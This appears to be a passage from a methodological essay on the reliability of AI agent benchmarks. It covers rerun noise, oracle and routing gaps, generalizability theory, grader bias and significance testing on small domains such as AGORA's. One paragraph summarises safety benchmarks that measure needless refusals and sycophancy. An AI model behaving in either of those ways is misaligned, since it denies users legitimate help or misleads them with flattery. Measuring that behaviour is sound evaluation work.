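The data for this comparison should already exist. Maloo ran every model three times on the full set of tasks, kept the run with the highest total score, and reports that the best and worst runs typically differed by 1 to 3 percentage points. Totals can be this stable even when individual results change, because new passes and new failures cancel out. The erratic model described above, which has an even chance of passing each of 108 tasks, would also typically vary by about 3 points.

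Other agent benchmarks also show this cancellation. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark tests AI agents as teammates, ran each test with three random seeds. Models' overall scores from different seeds correlated at 0.98 or higher, yet only 79% of tests had the same result in all three runs. When three pass-or-fail results are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree. So on average, two runs disagreed on two thirds of the remaining 21%, or about 14% of tests.

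*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on short web page operations, such as moving a slider or filtering a table. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but its result changed between runs on 17.3% of the tasks. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed 72% both times.

Longer tasks can be much less stable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, results varied between runs for 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and the model passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Since run noise can be large or nearly absent, a benchmark has to measure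 it.

Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger set of repeats in *MultiVerse*. They tested 12 models with five scaffolds on 396 tasks involving services such as email, calendars and payments, and ran every combination three times. The paper gives the share of tasks that each model passed every time and the share it passed at least once, which is enough to calculate rerun overlap. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, passed 5.6% of tasks in all three runs and 35.1% at least once, so 29.5% had mixed results and two runs disagreed on 19.7% on average. With an average pass rate of 18.7%, two runs would both pass 8.9% of tasks and at least one would pass 28.5%, which is an overlap of 0.31.

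| Source | Agent | Pass rate | Overlap between two of its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 0.98 |
| Guan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, with access to page structure | 95% | 0.97 |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, screenshots only | 53% | 0.72 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 0.85 |
| Yang and colleagues | GLM 5.2 | 34% | 0.43 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19% | 0.31 |

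Reruns of DeepSeek V4 Flash overlap with each other about as much as Opus overlaps with GPT. The disagreement in *KWBench* could therefore be noise, but the tasks are different and Opus may be far more consistent between runs. We can't tell without Opus's rerun overlap.

Overlap in the table also tends to rise with the pass rate, so Jaccard values from benchmarks of different difficulty are not comparable. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), which varied how much text models could generate per question, found an average overlap of 0.741 between models at generous limits and concludes that they still solve meaningfully different items. But the overlap would also be 0.74 for two unrelated models that each pass 85% of items, or for two runs of one model that has an 85% chance of passing each item.

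### Subtracting the baseline

When reruns are available, the disagreement between them can be subtracted as a baseline, as Yang and colleagues did for scaffolds. Rerunning the same model with the same scaffold changed 21% to 22% of results, while switching from a simple scaffold to one of four commercial or open-source assistants changed 24.7%. After each comparison was matched with its own reruns, the excess from switching was 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 3.6), so most of the disagreement between scaffolds would have appeared without any change of scaffold.

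It would be a mistake to conclude that scaffolds hardly matter, and the paper warns against treating the excess as the share of results that the scaffold caused. Suppose one agent passes an item with probability p and another with probability q. They disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Their reruns disagree with probabilities 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is

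(p − q)².

The excess is therefore the average squared gap between the two success rates. An excess of 3.1% means the typical (root-mean-square) gap on an item is √0.031, or about 18 percentage points. The scaffolds differ substantially on individual tasks, even though their average scores are almost the same.

The same subtraction works for two models. Opus and GPT disagree on 25% of the tasks in *KWBench*. If reruns of the same model disagreed on 22% of tasks on average, the typical gap between the two models' success rates on a task would be about 17 points. At 5%, it would be about 45 points. This gap includes any difference in overall ability, so a large gap alone is not evidence of specialization.

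### Coverage and extra attempts

Another reason coverage needs a baseline is that eight models together get eight attempts at each task, while Opus alone gets one. Opus covers 61 tasks, and adding GPT raises the total to 82. Gemini 3.1 Pro then brings it to 95, and the other five models bring it to 113. Some of that growth would happen if Opus attempted the tasks again.

Reruns can greatly increase coverage. In the data from Yang and colleagues, the average agent passes 49.2% of tasks in one run and 65.6% in at least one of three, a gain of 16.4 points without a second model. DeepSeek V4 Flash rises from 18.7% to 35.1%, which is 1.9 times as many tasks. By comparison, the first three models in *KWBench* cover 1.6 times as many tasks as Opus alone.

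*Select-then-Solve* (2026) makes the same inference about methods that *KWBench* makes about models. It compares five ways of structuring an agent's reasoning with an oracle that counts a task as solved if any of the five solves it. The oracle scores 17.1 points above the best single method, which the paper presents as proof of "genuine complementarity" rather than noise. But the oracle gets five attempts at each task while the best method gets one, and Yang and colleagues saw a gain of about the same size from two extra runs.

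A fair test compares one run each of eight models with eight runs of the best model. If eight runs of Opus together solved 45% of the tasks, only about 6 points of the eight models' combined 50.7% would be a gain from using different models. Such a gain would be good evidence that the models complement each other, because the other seven are weaker than Opus and would have to overcome that disadvantage. Failing to beat the reruns would be weaker evidence against complementarity, because the weaker models could still have special strengths that don't fully compensate for their lower overall ability.

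### What a router could gain

Maloo describes the 50.7% as the result of routing across the eight models, but a router has to choose a model before seeing any answers. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of passing an item, at least one will pass 75% of the time, but a router that commits to one model will succeed only 50% of the time, however well it chooses. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) separates coverage, the chance that at least one model passes, from the success rate a router can achieve, and argues that coverage is not an attainable target for a single-call router.

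*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measures this difference for strong models, using 30 responses from every model to every problem. The best single model scored 96.1%. Choosing the model with the highest measured success rate on each problem raised this to 97.4%, while coverage was 98.0%. An evaluator with only one response per model would have reported an oracle score between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which response they kept. For one pair of models, this range was nearly 3 points wide, although choosing the better model for each problem added only 0.6 points.

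Even those estimates of the gain from choosing are too high, because the model with the highest measured success rate on an item is often the luckiest. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured this effect, the winner's curse, in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained one vision-language model five times, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a version answered it correctly at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to add 11.3 points of coverage over the best single version.

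They then shuffled the 80 results for each problem among the five versions, which removes any real difference between them. The gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they chose versions using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap fell to 2.0 points. Their second test also keeps each version's total score fixed during the shuffle, which matters for agent leaderboards because some models are better overall.

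Neither test is very sensitive. With 16 answers per problem, each detected a real gap of about 5 points only half the time, so a negative result doesn't rule out modest specialization. Both tests did detect specialization when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained versions more heavily on different datasets.

Some evidence suggests that large differences between models persist across repeated runs. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten responses from each of nine models to 5,000 questions and used the majority result for each model. The oracle's accuracy stayed close to its value from single responses, so run noise alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the study used questions rather than agent tasks, and a majority vote remains noisy when a model's success rate is near 50%.

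The best evidence for agents comes from the data company Toloka. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) analyses 18 models on business tasks such as processing refunds. Each model runs each task five times and gets credit only if all five runs pass. By this standard, the best single model solves 48% of tasks, while choosing the best of the top six models for each task would solve 69%.

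Requiring five passes excludes most lucky successes but doesn't remove the winner's curse. If six models each pass a task 87% of the time, each has a 50% chance of passing five times in a row, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will. The oracle would count this task as passed almost every time, although no model is better at it than any other. Some of the 21-point gap could come from tasks like this.

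A router would also need to predict which model to use. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that an oracle gap shows only that correct answers exist somewhere in the group, and a rule may not be able to find them in advance. Choosing a model by domain recovered only 1.6 of the 21 points in de la Gueronniere's data. Either the models' strengths are much narrower than a domain, or much of the gap is luck. One could help separate these explanations with Toloka's five repeated runs by choosing a model for each task from two runs and scoring it on the other three. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) applies a simpler version of this check with two runs per item, and treats any lead that reverses between them as noise.

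## Splitting score variation into its sources

Subtracting the disagreement between reruns separates run noise from real differences between two agents, but it doesn't show whether those differences belong to a domain, to single items or to the agents' overall level. Generalizability theory estimates together how much run noise and each of these sources add to the variation in a benchmark's score table. It then uses the estimates to predict how well a result would hold up with new items or more runs. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) for measurements such as exams, where a mark depends on the questions, the day and the examiner as well as on the student.

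### A score as a sum of effects

Let X be the result of one run, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The theory writes it as the average of all results, μ, plus six effects:

X = μ + M + D + I + MD + MI + e

| Effect | Meaning | Variance in an invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| M | The model's overall level | 0.0075 |
| D | The shared difficulty of the domain | 0.0100 |
| I | The shared difficulty of the item, compared with others in its domain | 0.0800 |
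| MD | The model's advantage in the domain (specialization) | 0.0025 |
| MI | The model's advantage on the single item, beyond all of the above | 0.0500 |
| e | Run noise | 0.0900 |

Each effect averages zero, and if the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the results. Here the sum is 0.24, the variance of passes and failures when the pass rate is 60% (0.6 × 0.4). MD's variance is 0.0025, only about 1% of the total. But its square root is 0.05, so models typically score 5 percentage points above or below what their overall level and the domain's difficulty predict, which is easily enough to affect which model someone should choose.

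Which effects count as signal depends on the question. For an overall ranking of models, M is the signal and MD is a nuisance, because it makes the ranking depend on the choice of domains. For a domain profile, meaning a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses around its own average, MD is the signal. M, D and I then drop out, because the profile subtracts the averages and all the models face the same items. Only MI and e can distort it, and averaging over items shrinks both. With n items per domain and r runs per item,

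reliability of the profile = σ²(MD) / (σ²(MD) + σ²(MI)/n + σ²(e)/(n·r)).

With 30 items per domain and one run, this is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0017 + 0.0030), or 0.35. If the benchmark's designers wrote 30 new items per domain and tested the same models again, the old and new profiles would correlate at only about 0.35.

The same benchmark would rank the models well overall. If it has five domains, the reliability of the overall ranking is 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.0025/5 + 0.14/150), or 0.84. A leaderboard's overall ranking can therefore be reliable even when its breakdown by domain is mostly noise.

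The formula also predicts what a larger benchmark would achieve, a calculation known as a decision study:

| Items per domain | Runs per item | Attempts by each model per domain | Reliability of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.52 |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.60 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.73 |

For the same 150 attempts, new items help more than reruns because reruns average out only run noise, and new items also average out MI.

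### Why some runs have to be repeated

With one run per item, MI and e both affect the same single result, so evaluators can estimate only the sum of their variances, 0.14. A second run of the same model on the same item lets evaluators separate the two, because MI is identical in both runs and cancels out of the difference. For pass-or-fail results, the run variance is half the rate at which two runs disagree. If reruns disagree on 18% of items, σ²(e) is 0.09, and the other 0.05 is the variance of MI. Rerunning a random subset of items is enough for this estimate.

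The split between MI and run noise does not affect the reliability of a benchmark with single runs, because the formula then divides both variances by the same n. It does matter for deciding whether to add runs. Five runs per item would raise the reliability from 0.35 to 0.73 if the whole 0.14 were run noise, but would leave it at 0.35 if the 0.14 were all MI.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

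Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, account for 29,923 of the runs, which used 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many sources, and serve as a check on the pooled results.

Their analysis adds the scaffold, A, as a source of variation. Within each benchmark, it models the log-odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success:

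log-odds = β + I + M + A + IM + IA + MA.

Here β is a constant. Each of the other effects follows a normal distribution whose variance the researchers estimate by Bayesian methods. A pass then occurs at random with probability p. On the log-odds scale, the theory counts this randomness as a residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. For n tasks and a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

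σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/n + σ²(MA)/a + 3.29/(n·a)).

If the aim is to rank complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, then M, A and MA all count as signal. The noise is (σ²(IM) + σ²(IA) + 3.29)/n, and adding tasks can make it arbitrarily small.

The nine benchmarks range from reproducing the results of scientific papers (CORE-Bench Hard) to navigating live websites (Online-Mind2Web):

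| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
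| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Buyers can use Online-Mind2Web to find which combination of model and scaffold works best on the kind of task it tests, but it provides very little evidence about which model would do best with another scaffold.

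A related measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores under two different scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves. In the pooled data, there is an 84% probability that results on single tasks vary more between scaffolds than between models.

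The figures for individual benchmarks are less certain than their three decimal places suggest, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and most models did not run with all of them. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. One model gives little evidence of how scaffolds reorder models, so the estimate there must depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. Still, the gap between systems and models appears in all nine benchmarks, and it is wide even for CORE-Bench Hard, which has the best data.

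### What more tasks cannot fix

The last column of the table follows from a short proof. As n grows, every term divided by n shrinks to zero, but σ²(MA)/a does not change. Reliability therefore cannot exceed σ²(M)/(σ²(M) + σ²(MA)/a), however many tasks the benchmark has. Of the nine benchmarks, τ-bench Airline has the most to gain from adding tasks, but its reliability could rise by at most 0.097.

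Hardy and colleagues also fitted one model to all nine benchmarks together, which adds effects for the benchmark and its interactions. A ranking meant to hold across many kinds of agent work has an extra source of error, because some models do relatively better on some benchmarks. Reducing this error requires more benchmarks, not just more tasks from the same one. For the same total number of tasks, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

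The estimated standard deviations show why pooling benchmarks raises reliability. In log-odds, they are 0.78 for models, 0.52 for the model-by-benchmark interaction, 0.36 for the model-by-scaffold interaction and 0.55 for the interaction of all three. Squaring these gives the variances. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, a single benchmark has a reliability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the two variances that involve benchmarks, 0.27 and 0.30, by nine and raises reliability to 0.76. Pooling also saves money. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a projected reliability of 0.71.

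A better estimate of a model's overall level should also agree better with other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimated model effects with four outside benchmarks, each time leaving out any of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks that overlapped with the outside one. Kendall's tau averaged 0.789 for the model effects and 0.463 for a simple average of scores. The model effects agreed better on all four, but each outside benchmark shares only 6 to 20 models with the leaderboard, and the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero in each case. Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting for uneven testing. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, so a simple average is higher for models that happened to get easier benchmarks or better scaffolds.

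Pooling averages away the effect that matters for specialization, the pairing of model and benchmark, which is MD if each benchmark counts as a domain. Its standard deviation of 0.52 is about 13 percentage points for a model near 50%, so these data do suggest substantial specialization. But it is difficult to measure reliably. The point estimates imply that with 50 tasks per benchmark and the same scaffold for all of them, a model's profile across benchmarks would have a reliability of about 0.41. Unlimited tasks would raise this only to 0.47, because much of the profile would still reflect how well the model suits that scaffold on each benchmark. Adding a second scaffold instead would raise it to 0.58.

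This calculation is rough and is not in the paper. The 95% interval for the 0.52 runs from 0.12 to 0.80, and replacing the 0.52 with either endpoint changes the 0.41 to 0.04 or 0.62.

The data also contain few repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so the analysis cannot separate an advantage specific to that combination from run noise or inconsistent grading. All three go into the residual. This matters less for the reliability of model rankings, where the whole residual counts as error. The statistical method also strongly affects how much variation seems to come from pairings of model and task. The Bayesian estimates attribute at most 12% of the variance in any benchmark to these pairings. A method based on distances between results attributes 40% to 57% to them, partly because it has no separate residual, so their share includes run noise.

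### Shares within one model, and small panels

Other papers report a share of variance for domain that does not measure specialization, though it may look as if it does. In *LiveClawBench*, Long, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 17 agents three times each on 134 personal-assistant tasks in ten domains. They labelled each task with the factors that make it complex, such as an unstated goal or a need to coordinate several services. They then split the variance in task scores between domain and complexity, separately for each model. Because domain and complexity overlap, they used Shapley shares, which average what a set of labels adds when it enters the analysis first and when it enters second.

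| Models, by overall score | Domain | Complexity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Middle six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

Long and colleagues conclude that complexity explains more than domain for all but the weakest models. This may help designers decide which tasks to write, but each analysis covers a single model, so the domain share mixes D with MD and could consist entirely of D. The share is also small. Dividing the 134 tasks into ten arbitrary groups would explain about 9/133 of the variance, or 6.8%, by chance, unless the analysis corrects for this. The study's design would support a full decomposition because it includes many models, many tasks and three runs of each.

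The number of models matters as much as the number of runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. For the five models with complete data, the reliability of an average safety score was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879).

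Reasonable changes to the analysis move the estimate a long way:

- Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58.
- Using the data before exclusions gives 0.00.
- Including the sixth model, with a method that tolerates missing data, gives 0.37.

Five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models in general vary, even with tens of thousands of responses. If the scores were perfectly accurate and normally distributed across models, a variance estimated from five models would still have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. With 12 models, the interval would be about 0.5 to 2.9 times the estimate. Gringras projects that a design with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would reach 0.51, but this projection relies on the same uncertain variances.

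Gringras argues against using a single safety score to decide whether to deploy a model. The result supports that caution but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't show that such a score is unreliable. Even a small panel like this one, with six models, can show convincingly that its own members differ. Among single responses, the pairing of model and benchmark explains 1.9% of the variance, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by the models' overall level. These correspond to standard deviations of roughly 6 and 5 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with so many responses. But five or six models are too few to support conclusions about models outside the panel.

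### Percentages and log-odds

The size of MD depends on the scale, because a lead can grow in percentage points while the odds ratio stays the same. Suppose model A passes 95% of coding items and 70% of web items, while model B passes 85% and 41%. An additive analysis of the percentages would predict 99.75% for A on coding. It would count A's 4.75-point shortfall there as a weakness, and A's 4.75-point excess on the web as a strength. In log-odds, A leads by 1.21 in both domains, so MD is zero.

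The better scale depends on the question. Percentages reflect what users experience, and A's larger lead on web tasks may well be worth paying more for. But percentages can't go above 100 or below 0, so leads shrink near either end even if the models' abilities don't change. Log-odds are therefore better for asking whether A has a strength on web tasks that its general ability doesn't explain.

The analysis has to apply log-odds to individual items. Suppose half the items in a domain are trivial and the other half impossible. Then A and B both score about 50%, however much they differ in ability, and the log-odds of their domain scores are about equal. Converting domain averages to log-odds would therefore replace one false interaction with another.

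Hardy and colleagues estimate that on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems on which every model scores below 10%, the shared difficulty of tasks accounts for 23% of the variance when scores are expressed as percentages and 72% when they are expressed as log-odds. A paper that reports variance shares should state which scale it uses and preferably show that its conclusion about specialization holds on both.

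### How consistent are repeated runs?

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured run noise with the intraclass correlation. For one agent, this is the variance between questions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between runs. They ran most agents 64 times per question on GAIA, whose questions require tools, and on 50 FRAMES questions, which require combining information from several documents.

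Mustahsan and colleagues compared two agents on GAIA and found intraclass correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 across its three difficulty levels. On FRAMES, the correlation ranges from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight agents. They interpret high values as consistency, and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o scores 6.6% with a correlation of 0.304, while GPT-5 scores 44.2% with a correlation of 0.629, which they take to mean that GPT-5 is more consistent.

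The published variances imply that two runs of GPT-4o would disagree on about 9% of these questions, and two runs of GPT-5 on about 19%, so GPT-4o is the more consistent of the two in absolute terms. Its intraclass correlation is low because it fails nearly every question, which leaves little variation between questions relative to the noise between runs. The intraclass correlation doesn't measure specialization either, because the variance between questions combines D, I, MD and MI. An agent with no special strengths could have a high value.

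Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the estimates fall as runs accumulate, and recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. Much of the fall comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores. With few runs, those averages still contain run noise. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the estimate drops from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. Subtracting the leftover noise, a standard correction, changes these to 0.57 and 0.56. Two runs per question can therefore be enough, but on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions, the estimate remains unstable even after the correction.

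A stable total score doesn't show that a model's domain scores are stable. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on tasks involving office software, professional conversations and, for the nine models that can process images, multimodal material. On the 161 office tasks, the standard deviation of a model's average score between runs was typically only 1.2 percentage points, much less than the gaps between models.

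Results on single tasks varied far more, even though the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which is meant to minimise randomness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed 80.8% of the office tasks at least once, but Claude passed 70.8% all three times and Gemini only 55.9%. Gemini therefore passed about a quarter of the tasks in some runs but failed them in others.

Run noise averages out less in a small domain. If single tasks were equally noisy, a standard deviation of 1.2 points over 161 tasks would become 3.2 points over the 22 tasks in the benchmark's document and image domain. That figure excludes variation due to which 22 tasks the designers chose. Ye and colleagues emphasise that each multimodal domain has a different leader, but the leads are small. The best model passed 9 of 27 coding tasks in all three runs, and the runner-up passed 8. In the document and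 image domain, the counts are 12 and 10 out of 22.

The environment also affects run noise, so some of a model's apparent inconsistency may come from an unreliable web service. When Ye and colleagues made a growing share of tool calls fail at random, the models still passed nearly as many tasks at least once in three runs, but passed far fewer in all three.

### Graders as a source of variation

Graders also contribute to score variation. A strict judge, like a hard item, lowers every model's score by a similar amount, so the effect cancels out when models are compared. A judge that favours one model's style biases the comparison, and if that style matters more in some domains than in others, the bias will look like specialization.

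In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the work of nine others on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific assistant. The judges largely agreed on the order of the models but not on the level of their scores. A score of 8 out of 10 was meant to indicate work a scientist would accept with minor edits, and zero, one or two models reached it, depending on the judge. The judges also disagreed about first place. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest average across judges, at 8.04, but two of the three preferred Claude Opus 5. Brueckner and colleagues sensibly treat the order as reproducible, the score levels as a product of the judging, and first place as unresolved.

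Their results also show that scientific accuracy was a shared difficulty. All nine models scored lower for it than for communication, by 1.11 points on average.

Automatic graders can create larger errors than judges do. In a side experiment, Gringras found a gap of 48 percentage points between two agent frameworks on a test of factual recall. The grading program looked for a single capital letter, and in longer responses it picked up the pronoun "I". One framework tended to produce long responses and the other single letters, so the error penalised only the first. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the fault by reading the raw responses, and repeating the runs would not have exposed it.

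A benchmark that uses different judges in different domains should check whether a judge's bias explains a model's apparent strength in one of them. *Claw-Eval* uses Gemini 3 Flash to judge office and multimodal tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 both judges the professional conversations and plays the user in them. Claude could therefore appear strong in conversation because it scores its own style more highly. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving both roles to GPT-5.4 and then to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the three models they retested, Claude led by 2.6 points with itself in both roles, by 2.6 with GPT and by 5.3 with Gemini, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its lead.

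## Small item sets and small groups of models

Variance estimates describe how reliable a benchmark is on average, but readers often have a narrower question, such as whether one model's lead in one domain is real. The benchmark AGORA is a useful example because its developers draw strong conclusions from domains with only 29 to 71 questions each.

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 362 questions about large archives of workplace documents. For each question, an agent has to find evidence scattered over several files, reconcile differences in units or definitions, and compute a single number. Every model used the same scaffold, which offers only a command line, and attempted each question once. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% correctly, and GPT-5.5 came second with 54.7%.

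Guo and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends largely on the pairing of model and domain, not on the domain alone. Their main example is business, which is Gemini's best domain and GPT's worst. The counts, standard errors and tests below are new calculations from their published accuracies.

### A lead that comes from one domain

| Domain | Questions | Gemini correct | GPT correct | Gemini's lead, in points | Standard error |
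|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 71 | 47 | 43 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Architecture | 29 | 20 | 17 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Business | 50 | 36 | 19 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| Education | 49 | 29 | 24 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Finance | 39 | 16 | 21 | −12.8 | 11.2 |
| Health | 34 | 22 | 18 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Law | 35 | 18 | 22 | −11.4 | 11.8 |
| Technology | 55 | 27 | 34 | −12.7 | 9.4 |

Outside business, both models answer 179 of 312 questions correctly. Gemini's whole lead on the leaderboard therefore comes from one domain with 50 questions.

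The standard error of a domain score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. If the two models' results are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between them combines the two:

√(0.72 × 0.28/50 + 0.38 × 0.62/50) = 0.094, or 9.4 percentage points.

The business gap is 3.6 times as large. Specialization, however, requires Gemini's lead in business to differ from its lead elsewhere, which is zero with a standard error of 3.96 points. The test is

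z = (34.0 − 0)/√(9.35² + 3.96²) = 3.35,

and a difference this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.0008. Comparing the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentages gives about 0.002, so the choice of scale matters little here.

The law results give almost no evidence about which model is better. GPT leads Gemini 22 to 18 on 35 questions, an 11-point gap, and the 95% interval runs from a 12-point lead for Gemini to a 34-point lead for GPT. With 35 questions, a test would need a true gap of about 33 points to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting an 11-point gap that often would take about 290 questions. Guo and colleagues cite GPT's lead in law and technology as a reason why a leaderboard built on one domain would misrank the models. Specialization might have that effect, but a leaderboard with 35 questions would often misrank the models even if neither specialized.

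Their domain analysis subtracts each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy in each domain. This adjusts for differences in overall accuracy between models, but not for some domains being harder for all of them. For the five strongest models, business is about 5 points harder than the benchmark as a whole. Adjusting for this too puts Gemini 17.8 points above expectation in business and GPT 11.5 points below. The third-placed model, GLM-5.1, also answers only 19 of the 50 business questions correctly, so Gemini's strength in business is more unusual than GPT's weakness.

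### How many comparisons

A probability of 0.0008 is convincing for a comparison chosen in advance. But a table with eight domains and eight models offers many chances to find something striking. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the probability by the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons | Number | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and GPT in every domain | 8 | 0.0065 |
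| Every pair of the five strongest models in every domain | 80 | 0.065 |
| Every pair of all eight models in every domain | 224 | 0.18 |

The business result holds under the first correction but not the other two. The right correction depends on how the comparison was chosen. A reader who planned to compare the top two models needs to correct for eight domains, while one who searched the whole table for the sharpest contrast needs to correct for all 224 comparisons. The business gap probably attracted attention because it was the sharpest.

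Benchmark papers that correct for multiple comparisons often count only some of the comparisons they make. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of MRI scanning, corrects for its nine question categories within each pair of models but not for the number of pairs. This works for a hospital that is already deciding between two models, but it is too lenient for a claim that some model in the table has a special strength.

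Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, as they do here because all 28 model pairs in a domain are compared on the same questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations and found that the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for this overlap, performed well with at least 30 items. Romano–Wolf needs per-question results, not just domain totals.

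### What results on single questions would add

Per-question results would also make the business test more precise. If the two models tend to pass and fail the same questions, some of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The calculation above did not include this effect because it used only domain totals.

Here are two ways in which the same totals, 36 and 19 out of 50, could have come about:

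| | Only Gemini correct | Only GPT correct | Both correct | Neither correct | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unrelated results | 22 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 19 | 2 | 17 | 12 | 7.8 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the models differ and checks whether they split evenly. A split of 22 to 5 has a probability of 0.0009 by chance, and a split of 19 to 2 has a probability of 0.0001. (These are mid-p values, which count half the probability of the observed split and all the probability of more extreme ones.)

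The same gain applies to the test of specialization. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.3 both in business and elsewhere, z would rise from 3.35 to 4.0, and the probability corrected for all 224 comparisons would be 0.014. A correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to bring that probability below 0.05. Some positive correlation is very likely, because all eight models failed 56 of AGORA's questions, and only about nine such questions would be expected if their results were unrelated. So whether the benchmark's clearest case of specialization is statistically significant may depend on per-question results, which the evaluation generated but the table of accuracies omits.

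All these tests assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Questions within an AGORA domain draw on the same archive, and several may depend on the same kind of report. If GPT misreads one publisher's tables, it may fail every question that depends on them, and the true standard error would be larger than the calculated one.

### When the normal approximation fails

The standard errors above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests this approximation on small benchmarks by simulating models with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. A large total across subtasks doesn't help because, as Bowyer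 and colleagues point out, questions from different subtasks don't come from one distribution. The relevant sample size for architecture in AGORA is therefore its 29 items, not the full 362.

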